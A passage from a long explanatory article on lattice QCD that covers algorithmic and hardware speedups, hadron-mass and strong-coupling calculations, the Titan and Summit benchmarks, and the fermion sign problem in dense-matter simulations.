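The values in the last column increase almost entirely because the mass exponent fell from 3 to 1. Onogi gave a figure of 20- to 30-fold savings from the new algorithms without specifying a quark mass. This figure matches the table at pion masses just below 400 MeV.

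The bottom rows are less reliable because both formulas are extrapolations there. The timings behind the newer formula stopped at quark masses of about 20 MeV, or a pion mass of roughly 330 MeV. With the least favourable values in Jansen's formula, a prefactor of 1 and a mass exponent of 2, the physical point would take 30 teraflops-years instead of 2.7, which is still about a hundred times less than the Berlin forecast.

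The dependence on lattice spacing improved much less. Halving the spacing multiplied the required computation by 128 in the 2001 estimate, by 64 in Giusti's formula and by 16 to 64 in Jansen's. None of these algorithms could remove a factor of 16, because halving the spacing in a fixed four-dimensional volume gives 16 times as many sites. Correlation between configurations also remained a problem on fine grids, where some large-scale features of the gluon field change very slowly. Jansen expected boxes wider than 4 fm, or spacings below 0.05 fm, to be beyond the machines of 2008.

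The gain was large enough to change which simulations groups could attempt. Giusti calculated that generating 100 configurations with improved Wilson quarks of 15 MeV, in a 2.4 fm box at a spacing of 0.05 fm, would take 1.4 teraflops-years, compared with about 200 under the 2001 formula. By 2009 Onogi could list seven projects using Wilson, domain-wall or related quarks with pion masses down to about 300 MeV, and an eighth, by the Japanese PACS-CS collaboration, had reached about 150 MeV with improved Wilson quarks.

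## 2008 to 2026: particle masses and the strong coupling

With the new algorithms, groups could return to the light-hadron masses that GF11 and CP-PACS had calculated without quark loops. The Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) finished first and published its results in *Science* in 2008. In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009) list five requirements for a full calculation: loops of up, down and strange quarks simulated with an exact algorithm, a complete set of light hadrons, large boxes, pions of about 200 MeV or less, and at least three lattice spacings. They point out that every earlier calculation had failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

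### The spectrum of 2008

BMW used an improved version of Wilson's formulation of quarks, so the dispute over rooting did not affect its work. The lattice spacings were about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 fm, the boxes were up to 4 fm wide, and the lightest simulated pion had a mass of 190 MeV. The group extrapolated to the pion's natural mass of 135 MeV because simulating at that mass in a large enough box was still extremely demanding.

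The simulations treated up and down quarks as equally heavy, which left three free parameters. The pion and kaon masses fixed the two quark masses. The mass of the Xi, a baryon with two strange quarks, fixed the lattice spacing, and a separate analysis used the Omega instead. Neither baryon decays through the strong force, unlike the rho used in the quenched calculations.

The rho's mass was now an output of the calculation. In nature the rho decays into two pions almost at once, but in a finite box the energy levels are discrete and every state is stable. The rho's coupling to pairs of pions shifts the computed energy level, so BMW corrected for this with a method of Lüscher's that relates energy levels in a box to the masses of unstable particles.

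The table gives the nine output masses from the analysis based on the Xi. The errors combine the statistical and systematic parts.

| Particle | Measured (MeV) | Calculated (MeV) | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 775 | 775 ± 32 | 4.1 |
| K* | 894 | 906 ± 15 | 1.6 |
| Nucleon | 939 | 936 ± 33 | 3.5 |
| Lambda | 1,116 | 1,114 ± 16 | 1.4 |
| Sigma | 1,191 | 1,169 ± 23 | 2.0 |
| Delta | 1,232 | 1,248 ± 115 | 9.3 |
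| Sigma* | 1,385 | 1,427 ± 58 | 4.2 |
| Xi* | 1,533 | 1,565 ± 30 | 2.0 |
| Omega | 1,672 | 1,676 ± 25 | 1.5 |

All nine masses agree with experiment to within about one error. The nucleon is a fairly weak test, since its error is larger than the one CP-PACS quoted in 2000 (which was statistical only). The strange hadrons are a better test, because quenched QCD had made the mass gap between the kaon and the K* 10 to 16 per cent too small. BMW's masses give a gap of 411 ± 15 MeV, and the measured gap is 399 MeV.

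Algorithms contributed the most. Jansen, who reviewed the field that summer, called them the major factor in its recent progress, ahead of new computers and better formulations. BMW's formulation also helped, because it let the group do without very fine grids. Its quarks moved through gluon links that the program had smoothed by averaging each with its neighbours. In earlier tests, this formulation gave hadron masses within about 1 per cent of their continuum values on grids as coarse as 0.125 fm.

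### One group, one formulation

The spectrum calculation tested the method by reproducing masses that experimenters already knew. Jansen accepted it as a benchmark but objected that it came from one group using one lattice formulation of quarks. Jansen considered it mandatory for at least one other collaboration to repeat the work, preferably with a different formulation, before anyone called the spectrum a result of QCD itself.

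In his own comparison, nucleon masses from five types of quark fell into a narrow band, but values of the pion's decay constant, plotted the same way, scattered widely. He called the scatter "rather scary" and suspected poorly understood systematic errors.

Independent checks of the spectrum came piecemeal. According to *Light Hadron Masses and Decay Constants* (2009), a European group had calculated the nucleon and Delta masses at three lattice spacings with "twisted mass" quarks, a variant of Wilson quarks, but without strange quark loops. American groups were generating ensembles with staggered and domain-wall quarks on a new Blue Gene/P at Argonne. Blum (2009), in *High energy physics from high performance computing*, says early access to that machine put them about two years ahead of schedule.

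More computing was not always enough. Blum describes a domain-wall run with a pion mass of about 240 MeV that took over three times as long as expected. The group regained all the lost speed by splitting the determinant once more and making its Dirac solves a hundred times more accurate, which allowed longer steps along each trajectory.

The light hadrons in BMW's table are also the easy ones to calculate. As late as December 2025, Briceño wrote that physicists had reproduced only a small fraction of the known hadron masses directly from QCD.

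### Why the neutron is heavier than the proton

The neutron is 1.29 MeV, or 0.14 per cent, heavier than the proton. If the difference were less than about a third of that, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons. The neutron is heavier because it has two down quarks and the proton has one, and down quarks are heavier than up quarks. The proton's electric charge partly offsets this by adding to the proton's energy, and therefore its mass.

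The 2008 calculations could not address the neutron-proton mass difference, because they left out electromagnetism and gave the up and down quarks the same mass. In *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference* (2014, published in *Science* in 2015), Borsanyi, Dürr and colleagues gave the up, down, strange and charm quarks separate masses and added a photon field to the gluon field, but both changes caused difficulties.

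- **A tiny signal.** Electromagnetism changes most hadron masses by 1 per cent or less, so statistical noise can hide it. The group ran many of its simulations with an electromagnetic coupling of about 1/10 instead of 1/137, and others with none, and interpolated between them. Runs near the natural value confirmed that the mass differences grew in a straight line.
- **A long-range force.** Errors from the finite box normally shrink exponentially as the box grows, but with photons they shrink only as powers of 1/L. Theory fixes the first two terms of this correction exactly. The group fitted the next one, using boxes up to 8 fm wide.
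- **Slow sampling.** With standard hybrid Monte Carlo, the photon field took several thousand trajectories to produce an independent configuration. A new version, which treats each wavelength of the field separately, cut this drastically.

The result was 1.51 ± 0.28 MeV, which agrees with experiment and is five standard deviations from zero. BMW's previous calculation, which left electromagnetism out of the quark loops, had given a value only about one standard deviation from zero.

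| Mass difference | Total (MeV) | From quark masses | From electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron − proton | 1.51 ± 0.28 | 2.52 ± 0.29 | −1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Σ⁻ − Σ⁺ | 8.09 ± 0.19 | 8.09 ± 0.19 | 0 (by convention) |
| Ξ⁻ − Ξ⁰ | 6.66 ± 0.14 | 5.53 ± 0.24 | 1.14 ± 0.18 |
| D⁺ − D⁰ | 4.68 ± 0.16 | 2.54 ± 0.13 | 2.14 ± 0.13 |
| Ξcc⁺⁺ − Ξcc⁺ | 2.16 ± 0.20 | −2.53 ± 0.13 | 4.69 ± 0.20 |

This success had several causes. The group formulated the question in a new way by putting photons on the grid and exaggerating their coupling, but this would have been of little use without the faster photon algorithm. Computing then determined the precision, as the group chose quark masses and boxes that would let the machines available at six European sites reach five standard deviations.

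*The neutron-proton mass difference* (Romiti, 2022) reports a check by another group, using twisted mass quarks. The group treated electromagnetism and the quark mass difference as small corrections to ordinary QCD instead of simulating photons. They obtained 1.73 ± 0.69 MeV, consistent with the earlier result but much less precise.

The neutron, Σ and D differences had been measured before they were calculated. The last row was a prediction, because no experiment had measured the difference between the two Ξcc baryons, which contain two charm quarks and either an up or a down quark. The SELEX experiment had reported a Ξcc⁺ at 3,519 MeV. The LHCb experiment at CERN later found the Ξcc⁺⁺ about 100 MeV higher, and the two claims could not both fit the predicted gap of 2.16 MeV. *Observation of the doubly charmed baryon Ξcc+* (LHCb collaboration, 2026) now reports the Ξcc⁺ at 3,620 MeV, 1.8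 MeV below its partner. This agrees with the prediction and rules out the SELEX particle as the Ξcc⁺. It barely tests the exact size of the predicted gap, because the particle's unknown lifetime leaves the measured gap uncertain by up to 2 MeV.

### Numbers that experiments cannot supply alone

Some lattice results, such as the quark masses, have no direct measurement to compare with. BMW's next large project determined the light quark masses to better than 2 per cent (Dürr and Fodor, 2010, *Lattice QCD at the physical point*). The Particle Data Group (2026), which compiles the reference values of particle physics, regards decay constants and similar quantities as the most important lattice results for its purposes, because physicists need them to extract the strengths of quark decays from experimental data.

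Physicists can infer the strong coupling from collisions, but they have to model how quarks and gluons turn into the hadrons that reach the detector. Uncertainty in the coupling also limits what they can learn from the Large Hadron Collider, because the rate at which gluons produce Higgs bosons depends on the square of the coupling. In *High-precision calculation of the quark–gluon coupling from lattice QCD*, Dalla Brida, Höllwieser and colleagues (2026) put the resulting uncertainty in that rate at 2 to 4 per cent.

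A paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 gives a strong coupling of 0.11876 ± 0.00058 at 91 GeV, an error of about 0.5%. The only experimental inputs are hadron masses and decay rates, so collider predictions can use this value without relying on collider data to determine it.

### Step scaling

The difficulty is that a single lattice would have to cover very different distances. The box has to be several femtometres wide to hold hadrons, whose masses set the physical units, but the series in powers of the coupling becomes very accurate only at energies of around 70 GeV, which correspond to a distance of 0.0028 fm. A 5 fm box with a lattice spacing of 0.0028 fm, which would still be too coarse, would have about 10¹³ points, some 300,000 times as many as a 64³×128 grid.

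Most lattice groups compromise and extract the coupling at 1 to 3 GeV, where a large box and a fine enough grid are both computationally feasible. At these energies, the neglected terms of the series still matter, and using more configurations does not reduce the error they cause. *FLAG Review 2021* (2021), a survey of lattice results, found that this kind of error limited every method except step scaling.

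Martin Lüscher, Peter Weisz and Ulli Wolff proposed step scaling in 1991 and tested it on a model with one dimension of space. The finite size of the box had been a source of error, but they used it to set the energy scale of the coupling, which they defined as the inverse of the box width, μ = 1/L. A tiny box therefore gives the coupling at high energy, and it doesn't have to be large enough to hold a hadron. The calculation links a series of these boxes of different widths.

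1. The program simulates a box of width L and computes its coupling, u = g²(L).
2. It keeps the lattice spacing the same, doubles the number of points in each direction, and computes the coupling again. This is the coupling at half the energy.
3. It repeats the pair with finer grids, adjusted so that the first box always has the same coupling u, and extrapolates to zero spacing. The result is the step-scaling function, σ(u) = g²(2L).
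4. It uses σ(u) as the starting value for the next pair, whose boxes are twice as wide.

Each grid has to span no more than a factor of two in energy, and ten steps together cover a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Dalla Brida and colleagues needed between eight and nine factors of two to connect 70 GeV with 0.2 GeV, where the box is about 1 fm wide. When the energy is halved four times, from 70 to 4.4 GeV, the coupling in their scheme rises from 0.086 to 0.160.

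The chain yields only ratios of energies. To convert them to GeV, the group used a length of about 0.143 fm, which is easy to compute but can't be measured in a laboratory. Large-box simulations by several collaborations relate this length to hadron masses and decay constants.

### A second route through a world without quarks

The same collaboration, ALPHA, had used step scaling in 2017 to reach an error just under 0.7 per cent. *Determination of αs(mZ) by the non-perturbative decoupling method* (2022) explains that step scaling could reduce the error further but would take large computing resources. The group had meanwhile found a method that needed less computing, which it first described in *Non-perturbative renormalization by decoupling* (2019).

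The method starts at 0.8 GeV, which the chain of boxes has already reached. The program then raises the masses of all three quarks, step by step, to as much as 10 GeV. Such heavy quarks hardly affect physics at 0.8 GeV, so the theory behaves like one with gluons alone. The program can do the remaining steps to high energy in that simpler theory, without the computationally demanding determinant. A conversion factor, which theorists have calculated very accurately, then converts the result to QCD with light quarks.

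This is the quenched theory again, but its use is now justified because the error from leaving out the quarks shrinks as the inverse square of their mass, and the group can measure that error by repeating the calculation at several masses and extrapolating. The two routes gave 347 ± 11 and 342 ± 10 MeV for Λ, the energy that fixes the strength of the coupling at every scale.

Reformulating the question made this result possible, since Dalla Brida and colleagues estimate that the direct approach would need several orders of magnitude more computing power than exists. Computing power still limits how far the remaining error can be reduced. The simulations took 400 million core-hours, or about 46,000 years on a single processor core, and statistical errors still make up more than half of the variance.

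About a fifth of the variance comes instead from uncertainty in the 0.143 fm length. Lattice groups disagree about its value by more than their stated errors allow, so Dalla Brida and colleagues widened its error to cover all the precise values. Longer runs of their own simulations cannot remove this part of the variance.

### How the new value compares

The table compares the result with four others. The Particle Data Group's average comes from CERN Courier. The version of that average without lattice results comes from a talk by Ramos, a member of the ALPHA team, with the same title as the *Nature* paper. The lattice average is from the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), as reported in *Theoretical Summary* (2025). The last row is from *A Precise αs Determination from the R-improved QCD Static Energy* (2025), which uses lattice data on the energy of a heavy quark and antiquark held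 a fixed distance apart.

| Estimate | Coupling at 91 GeV | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Step scaling and decoupling, 2026 | 0.11876 ± 0.00058 | 0.49 |
| Particle Data Group average | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.76 |
| Same, without lattice results | 0.1175 ± 0.0010 | 0.85 |
| FLAG average, 2024 | 0.1183 ± 0.0007 | 0.59 |
| Static energy, 2025 | 0.1166 ± 0.0009 | 0.77 |

The new result's error is about a third smaller than that of the Particle Data Group average, but the two are not independent, because ALPHA's earlier step-scaling result has the most weight in that average. The new error is about 40 per cent smaller than that of the average without lattice results, and the two values differ by roughly one standard deviation. The static-energy value is two standard deviations lower.

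Collider data cannot yet settle such differences. *A Task Force on Strong Coupling Determinations from Event Shapes* (2026) reports that values of the strong coupling derived from event shapes in electron-positron collisions differ significantly, in both their central values and their estimated errors.

Jansen's objection of 2008 therefore applies here too. The two routes have very different systematic errors, but one collaboration carried out both, and they share the low-energy part of the chain. *FLAG Review 2021* had already called for a step-scaling calculation by an independent group. The Fermilab Lattice and MILC collaborations are working on a different check with staggered quarks, using large boxes to follow how the coupling changes with energy. In *Towards determination of the strong coupling αs(mZ) from four-flavor lattice QCD*, Mandlecha, Bazavov and colleagues (2026) aim for an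 error of about 0.3 per cent, but they have yet to extrapolate to infinite volume and zero lattice spacing.

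## Separating hardware gains from algorithmic gains

Physicists disagree about what had made realistic simulations possible by 2008. Jansen called better algorithms the major factor. *Lattice QCD and the Balkan physicists contribution* credits Moore's law, the exponential growth of computing power. *Lattice Gauge Theories at the Energy Frontier* (2013), an American planning document, rates algorithms at least as highly as hardware. The two are hard to separate because the size of any gain depends on the baseline used to measure it, and each kind of gain changes the value of the other.

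### What counts as a gain

Hardware gains increase the number of operations per second or per dollar, while algorithmic gains reduce the number of operations needed to compute the same physics with the same error.

Some of the field's largest savings in computation came from reformulating the question, which is neither a hardware gain nor an algorithmic one. Physicists calculated something else that led to the same answer, as the ALPHA collaboration did when it used a theory without light quarks to determine the strong coupling. The size of such a saving is always an estimate, because nobody has run the direct calculation. Improved quark formulations are a borderline case, since they reach the same error on a coarser grid.

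Counting operations can also overstate how much faster an algorithm runs. *Accelerating Lattice QCD Multigrid on GPUs Using Fine-Grained Parallelization* (Clark, Joó and colleagues, 2016) timed multigrid against the best earlier solver on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Multigrid was typically 5 to 8 times faster, and at best 10 times, although the GPUs performed 3 to 5 times fewer operations per second while running it. It therefore needed roughly 15 to 50 times fewer operations, but part of that saving was lost because it left more of the hardware idle.

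Solving for many sources at once helped Grebe get much closer to peak speed, but it hardly changes the number of operations per solve, so it counts as almost no gain when measured by operations.

The machine time needed to obtain a fixed physics result is a safer measure. To separate the hardware gain from the algorithmic gain, one can run both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines.

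### Titan and Summit

Joó, Jung and colleagues (2019) reported all four runs in *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale*. Each run computed one hybrid Monte Carlo trajectory on a 64³×128 grid, with improved Wilson quarks and a pion mass of 172 MeV, on either Titan or its successor, Summit.

The new program used multigrid for most of its Dirac solves, along with a more accurate integration formula and starting guesses from earlier solves. Multigrid made solves at light masses so quick that the group could also choose a better set of masses for splitting the determinant. *Accelerating Gauge Generation for Lattice QCD on Summit*, a poster by Clark, Joo and colleagues on the same benchmark, reports that the GPUs also exchanged data as 16-bit numbers. The "algorithmic" gain therefore includes a good deal of programming and tuning.

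| | Titan | Summit | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 4,006 s on 1,024 GPUs (1,140 GPU-hours) | 1,878 s on 128 GPUs (66.8 GPU-hours) | 17 |
| New program | 974 s on 512 GPUs (139 GPU-hours) | 439 s on 128 GPUs (15.6 GPU-hours) | 8.9 |
| Algorithmic gain | 8.2 | 4.3 | 73 (both together) |

New hardware alone cut the GPU-hours by a factor of 17, and new algorithms alone by 8.2. Together they cut them by a factor of 73. If the two gains were independent, the combined factor would be 140, so each improvement's factor is only about half as large once the other is in place.

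Gains multiply, so their shares have to be worked out with logarithms. If the hardware changes first, its share is

ln 17 / ln 73 ≈ 66 per cent

and if the algorithms change first, it is

ln 8.9 / ln 73 ≈ 51 per cent

The data don't favour either order. Averaging the two results gives a figure just under 60 per cent, but that average is a convention, not a measurement.

Part of the 17 also comes from using fewer GPUs rather than better chips. Titan's 1,024 GPUs held 32,768 grid points each, while each of Summit's 128 held eight times as many. Larger blocks of grid points need less data exchange per point, which saves GPU-hours on any machine. Joó and colleagues acknowledge this effect but don't quantify it.

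The 2016 tests on Titan give a rough idea of the size of this loss. On a grid of the same dimensions, the older solver used 1,421 GPU-seconds per solve on 64 GPUs and 6,298 on 512, or 4.4 times as many. If the benchmark lost as much efficiency, better chips account for a factor of only about 4 out of the 17. The true loss was probably smaller, because the benchmark's old solver was designed to exchange less data. The factor of 8.2 has a similar flaw, because the new program ran on half as many of Titan's GPUs as the old one. It was limited to 512 because multigrid's coarsest grid was too small to divide among more.

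The coarsest grid also helps explain why the hardware and algorithmic gains overlap. It has too few points to use a modern GPU fully, and Clark's *(Traditional) Computing Challenges in Lattice Field Theory* (2021) shows that the problem gets worse with each GPU generation.

The benchmark was also an unusually favourable case. DeTar (2019), in *ECP Software*, compares the first Summit results with those from older machines on six tests, two for each of three quark formulations. A slightly faster version of this benchmark improved 80-fold. Generating configurations improved 8.2-fold with staggered quarks and only 2.8-fold with domain-wall quarks, and one program was not yet running on Summit. The geometric mean of the six gains was 7.5.

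### Why the algorithmic gain has no single value

The algorithmic gain depends first on the quark mass. For Wilson quarks at a lattice spacing of 0.1 fm, the 2006 cost formula gives 7 times less computation than the 2001 formula for a 500 MeV pion, and 1,200 times less at the physical point. Both factors double at 0.05 fm. Grebe found only a twofold advantage from multigrid at the strange quark's mass on coarse lattices.

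The choice of observable matters as much, because some quantities need far more trajectories than others to produce an independent value. For a 24³×48 grid with a spacing of 0.125 fm, Farchioni and colleagues estimated that an independent value takes 9×10¹⁶ operations for the pion mass and 3×10¹⁸ for the average plaquette, a 33-fold difference within the same simulation.

The baselines for measuring algorithmic gains are also uncertain. *Future Perspectives in Lattice Field Theory* lists three estimates from the late 1990s of the computing needed for a large simulation with dynamical quarks: 2.5, 13 and 150 teraflops-years. The estimates assume different quark formulations, and an algorithm may seem a much greater advance when compared with the highest than with the lowest.

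Even with the physics fixed, the measured speedup from a better algorithm depends on the number of processors. On the 64³×128 grid, Clark and colleagues found that multigrid was about 5 times faster than the older solver on 64 GPUs, 10 times on 128 or 256, and 7 times on 512. The speedup rose at 128 GPUs partly because the older solver ran more slowly there than on 64, perhaps due to where the job was placed in the machine.

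Some algorithms are faster only on the large grids that large machines make possible. The work for a trajectory grows with the number of grid points V as V^(5/4) with a second-order integration formula and as V^(9/8) with a fourth-order one. Each fourth-order step takes more computing, so the fourth-order formula is slower on small grids. Its efficiency relative to the second-order formula grows only as V^(1/8), so going from 16³×32 to 64³×128 points multiplies V by 256 but doubles the relative efficiency.

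Multigrid also becomes worthwhile only past a certain threshold, because its setup can take as much work as 24 to 32 solves and it helps most with light quarks. A group with a 16-gigaflops machine in 1989 could not simulate light dynamical quarks on a large grid, so it would have gained little from multigrid even with the code. Faster hardware made the algorithm valuable. On Summit, by contrast, the hardware and algorithmic gains partly substituted for each other.

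### The outcome of the 1989 forecast

Wilson had forecast that lattice QCD would need a 10⁸ increase in computing power, which meant an exaflops machine. In 2008 Jansen said the forecast had not come true, because a few hundred teraflops were already enough for realistic simulations. That was only 3,000 to 30,000 times the computing power of 1989, so hardware had supplied about four of the eight orders of magnitude.

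The published algorithmic gains are too small to account for the other four orders of magnitude. They come to about 60-fold for a 300 MeV pion and about 1,200-fold at the physical point. Wilson had also asked for algorithmic advances on top of the 10⁸, so they would not count toward it. Either the forecast was too pessimistic by a factor of ten or more, or Wilson had a harder target in mind.

The unclear target is the main weakness in any verdict on the forecast. Wilson spoke of a useful interaction with experiment but did not define it in the sentence that Jansen quotes. The simulations that Jansen counts as realistic had pions well below 300 MeV, spacings down to about 0.05 fm and boxes at least 2.5 fm wide, and most groups still extrapolated from there to the physical point. Ukawa is stricter and considers lattice QCD to have been of uncertain reliability until groups could simulate quarks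 at their natural masses. By 2015 such calculations were routine, and the fastest computers had a peak speed of about 50 petaflops, a twentieth of an exaflops. The hardware half of the forecast was therefore too high by either standard.

The other half is better supported. According to *tmLQCD* (2009), which describes a widely used simulation program, the goal would have been completely out of reach even on petaflops machines without the then-recent algorithms.

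Exascale machines have since arrived, and *Aurora* (2025) reports that 16 scientific applications scaled to at least 2,000 nodes of Argonne's exascale machine. The *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Topical Group on Lattice Gauge Theory* (2022) suggests that future goals in lattice QCD may require more than another factor of ten from both algorithms and computing.

### A rough ledger, 1989 to 2026

The hardware entries start from Columbia's 256-processor machine of 1989. The single-group entry assumes the group gets 1 to 5 per cent of an exascale machine's time and sustains a tenth of peak speed. The algorithmic entries come from the comparisons above.

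| Entry | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the largest machines | 16 gigaflops to 1 exaflops | 60 million |
| Sustained speed available to one group, averaged over a year | 7 gigaflops to 1–5 petaflops | 140,000–700,000 |
| Generating configurations, 2001 to 2006 | Wilson quarks, 500 to 140 MeV pion | 7–1,200 |
| Generating configurations, 2016 to 2019 | Improved Wilson quarks, 172 MeV pion | 4–8 |
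| Dirac solves for measurement, by multigrid | Strange to light quarks | 2–10 |

Peak speed doubled about every 17 months. *Lattice Gauge Theories at the Energy Frontier* gives a similar doubling time, 18 months, for American lattice resources. The computing power available to a single group grew more slowly, because groups now share machines with other sciences.

For generating configurations, the two algorithmic entries multiply to a gain of between 5,000 and 10,000 near the physical point. For heavy quarks the total is closer to 10, since multigrid helps them less. Compared with the growth in computing available to one group, algorithms then account for roughly 15 to 45 per cent of the logarithmic gain. The upper figure may be too high because it relies on the extrapolated 1,200 and assumes that gains from different periods multiply fully, which they did not on Summit. Algorithms' share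 could also be understated, because the ledger leaves out all algorithmic progress between 1989 and 2001, for which there is no comparable before-and-after measurement. *Fermionic Monte Carlo algorithms for lattice QCD*, a 1997 review, already called progress in algorithms as impressive as progress in hardware.

The relative size of hardware and algorithmic gains also depends on the period and the machine. *Lattice Field Theory*, a review from around 2000, lists CP-PACS, which sustained 300 gigaflops, among the three leading machines. *SuperB* (2007), the design report for a proposed collider, gives 1 to 10 teraflops for the computers typically available to lattice groups at the time. That 3- to 33-fold gain is smaller than the 57-fold algorithmic saving for a 300 MeV pion over much the same years, so a group on a typical machine had good reason to agree with Jansen. But the 2008 calculation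 of the light-hadron spectrum ran on a Blue Gene/P at around 100 teraflops, more than 300 times the speed of CP-PACS, so it is fair to credit Moore's law for that calculation.

Nobody ran the same calculation in 1989 and 2026, so the ledger describes what the gains would have been on a fixed problem. Physicists used much of them to tackle harder problems. *Performance of lattice QCD programs on CP-PACS* estimates that adding quark loops multiplied the work by a hundred or more with 1990s algorithms. That would have more than offset the 73-fold gain between Titan and Summit.

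## The sign problem: a cost that grows exponentially

The computing times compared so far grow as powers of the box width, the inverse lattice spacing or the inverse quark mass, so faster machines and better algorithms have made new simulations possible. For matter at high density, computing time grows exponentially with the volume, so nobody can yet simulate the matter inside a neutron star directly from QCD, even though the equations are known and the grids need be no larger than usual.

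### Why the weights turn complex

Hybrid Monte Carlo works only if the weight det M exp(−S) is positive. To simulate dense matter, physicists add a chemical potential μ, which favours quarks over antiquarks, to the Dirac matrix. They usually quote results in terms of the baryon chemical potential, μ_B = 3μ.

Some of the closed quark paths that make up the determinant wind around the grid's time direction, whose length is the inverse of the temperature T. A path that winds once forwards represents a quark, and the same path run backwards represents an antiquark. Their contributions are complex conjugates, so at zero chemical potential the imaginary parts cancel. A nonzero chemical potential μ multiplies the quark contribution by exp(μ/T) and the antiquark contribution by exp(−μ/T), so the imaginary parts no longer cancel. The determinant becomes complex and cannot serve as a probability.

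Real-time processes are even harder to simulate, because the weights exp(iS) all have the same magnitude, so no configuration is more probable than any other. Lattice simulations therefore cannot directly compute quantities such as the viscosity of the hot matter created in heavy-ion collisions.

### The price of ignoring the phase

The obvious remedy is reweighting. One writes det M = |det M| exp(iφ), samples with the absolute value, and moves the phase φ into the quantity being averaged:

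⟨O⟩ = ⟨O exp(iφ)⟩₀ / ⟨exp(iφ)⟩₀

The subscript marks averages taken without the phase. The denominator, known as the average sign s, is the ratio of two normalising factors, Z for the true theory and Z₀ for the one without the phase. Each is the exponential of a free energy, Z = exp(−F/T), and free energy is proportional to the volume V. Therefore

s = Z/Z₀ = exp(−V Δf/T)

where Δf is the difference in free-energy density. Every exp(iφ) has magnitude one, so N independent configurations determine s with an error of about 1/√N. A relative error ε then requires

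N ≈ 1/(s²ε²)

If s is 0.1, the phase multiplies the number of configurations needed by 100, and an error of 1 per cent takes a million of them. A box twice as wide has eight times the volume, so s falls to 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. The factor becomes 10¹⁶, and a 1 per cent error takes 10²⁰ configurations. Peak computing speed has risen 60 million-fold since 1989. Using the whole increase for extra configurations would allow a box only 1.7 times wider, even if larger grids took no extra work.

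Cooling the matter also makes s smaller, because T is in the denominator of the exponent. *Lattice field theories with a sign problem* (Aarts and Sexty, 2026) describes the problem in cold matter with two equal quark flavours. Without the phase, the simulation describes a different theory, which fills with pions once μ exceeds half the pion mass, about 68 MeV. In QCD, nothing changes until μ reaches about a third of the nucleon mass, or 313 MeV, when nuclear matter forms. Between those values, nearly every sampled configuration belongs to the pion-filled matter, and the phases have to cancel its effects completely. Physicists call this the Silver Blaze problem, after the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that did nothing. The value of s is also small in neutron-star matter, which is cold and even denser.

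### What Troyer and Wiese proved

In 2005, Troyer and Wiese showed in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* that no algorithm is likely to avoid the exponential growth in computing time for every system, though one better than reweighting might avoid it for some.

They first defined a solution. It applies to a system that is easy to simulate when the minus signs are ignored, and it must compute averages with the signs included in a time

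t < κ ε⁻² Nⁿ βᵐ

where N is now the number of particles, β is the inverse temperature, and κ, n and m are constants. Making all the weights positive does not count if the work remains exponential. One can always remove the signs by finding every energy level of the system, for example, but the work for that is itself exponential in N.

The proof builds a system whose signs hide a hard puzzle.

1. Take a three-dimensional grid of spins that point up or down, and give each neighbouring pair a coupling of +J, −J or zero, chosen at will. Deciding whether any arrangement has an energy of E₀ or less is an NP-complete problem. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and a fast way would also solve every other problem in the class NP.
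2. At a low enough temperature, the average energy settles the question. It lies below E₀ + J/2 if such an arrangement exists and above E₀ + J if none does.
3. Replace the spins with quantum spins pointing along a different axis. The energies stay the same, but the mixed signs of the couplings now produce negative weights.
4. Ignore the minus signs, and an ordinary magnet is left, which known algorithms simulate quickly. All the difficulty therefore comes from the signs.

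A generic solution of the sign problem would thus solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

The theorem does not show that QCD is intractable. Its hard cases need a separate, freely chosen coupling for every pair of neighbours. QCD has only one coupling and a few quark masses, all identical everywhere on the grid, so there is no obvious way to encode a hard problem in them. Troyer and Wiese point out that particular systems can have solutions, and cite an algorithm that had already removed the sign problem from some lattice models. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) adds that no known test distinguishes the hard systems from the easy ones.

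### A model that a change of variables solved

The relativistic Bose gas has a severe sign problem in four dimensions. Each lattice site holds a complex number φ. The chemical potential makes the action complex because it gives different strengths to the terms that link a site to its neighbours forwards and backwards in time. Simulations can avoid the sign problem by not sampling φ.

1. Expand the exponential of each link term as a power series. The power chosen on a link is a whole number, which counts the particles that cross it.
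2. Do the integral over φ at every site by hand. It vanishes unless as many particles arrive at the site as leave it.
3. Sample the whole numbers that remain, which form closed loops. A loop that winds forwards in time has a factor exp(μ/T), and one that winds backwards has exp(−μ/T). Both are positive, so ordinary Monte Carlo works.

Nothing comparable is known for QCD. When physicists expand the gluon weight in a similar way, the integrals over 3×3 matrices yield both positive and negative weights. Some related theories don't need such an expansion. With two colours and an even number of flavours, the determinant is always positive, according to *Lattice results for the equation of state in dense QCD-like theories* (2025), so groups simulate dense two-colour matter with standard hybrid Monte Carlo.

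### The ways round, and where each one stops

The most widely used methods avoid simulating dense matter at all. One expands the pressure p in powers of μ_B/T,

p/T⁴ = Σ cₙ (μ_B/T)ⁿ

and calculates the coefficients cₙ at zero chemical potential, where the weights are positive. The sign problem comes back as noise, because higher coefficients involve larger cancellations. Groups have reached the sixth order in the continuum limit and the tenth at a single spacing, as Adam, Borsányi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite density lattice QCD without extrapolation*, report. The series also stops converging at the nearest singularity, so it cannot follow matter through a phase transition.

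Another approach uses an imaginary chemical potential. No real matter has one, but it keeps the determinant real, so researchers can simulate at negative μ_B², fit a smooth curve and continue it to positive values. The result depends on the choice of curve. Taylor series and imaginary chemical potentials give consistent results, and Aarts and Sexty put the reliable range of both methods at μ_B/T up to about 3.

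Adam and colleagues used brute force instead. They generated configurations at zero chemical potential, more than a million at some temperatures, and computed how much each contributes to states with a fixed number of baryons. This gave results at physical quark masses up to a μ_B of about 500 MeV, with no extrapolation in μ_B. It also avoided the ambiguous fourth root of a complex determinant, which can produce a false phase transition with staggered quarks. But the grid had only 16³×8 points and was about 2.7 fm wide. Doubling that width would raise the average sign to its eighth power.

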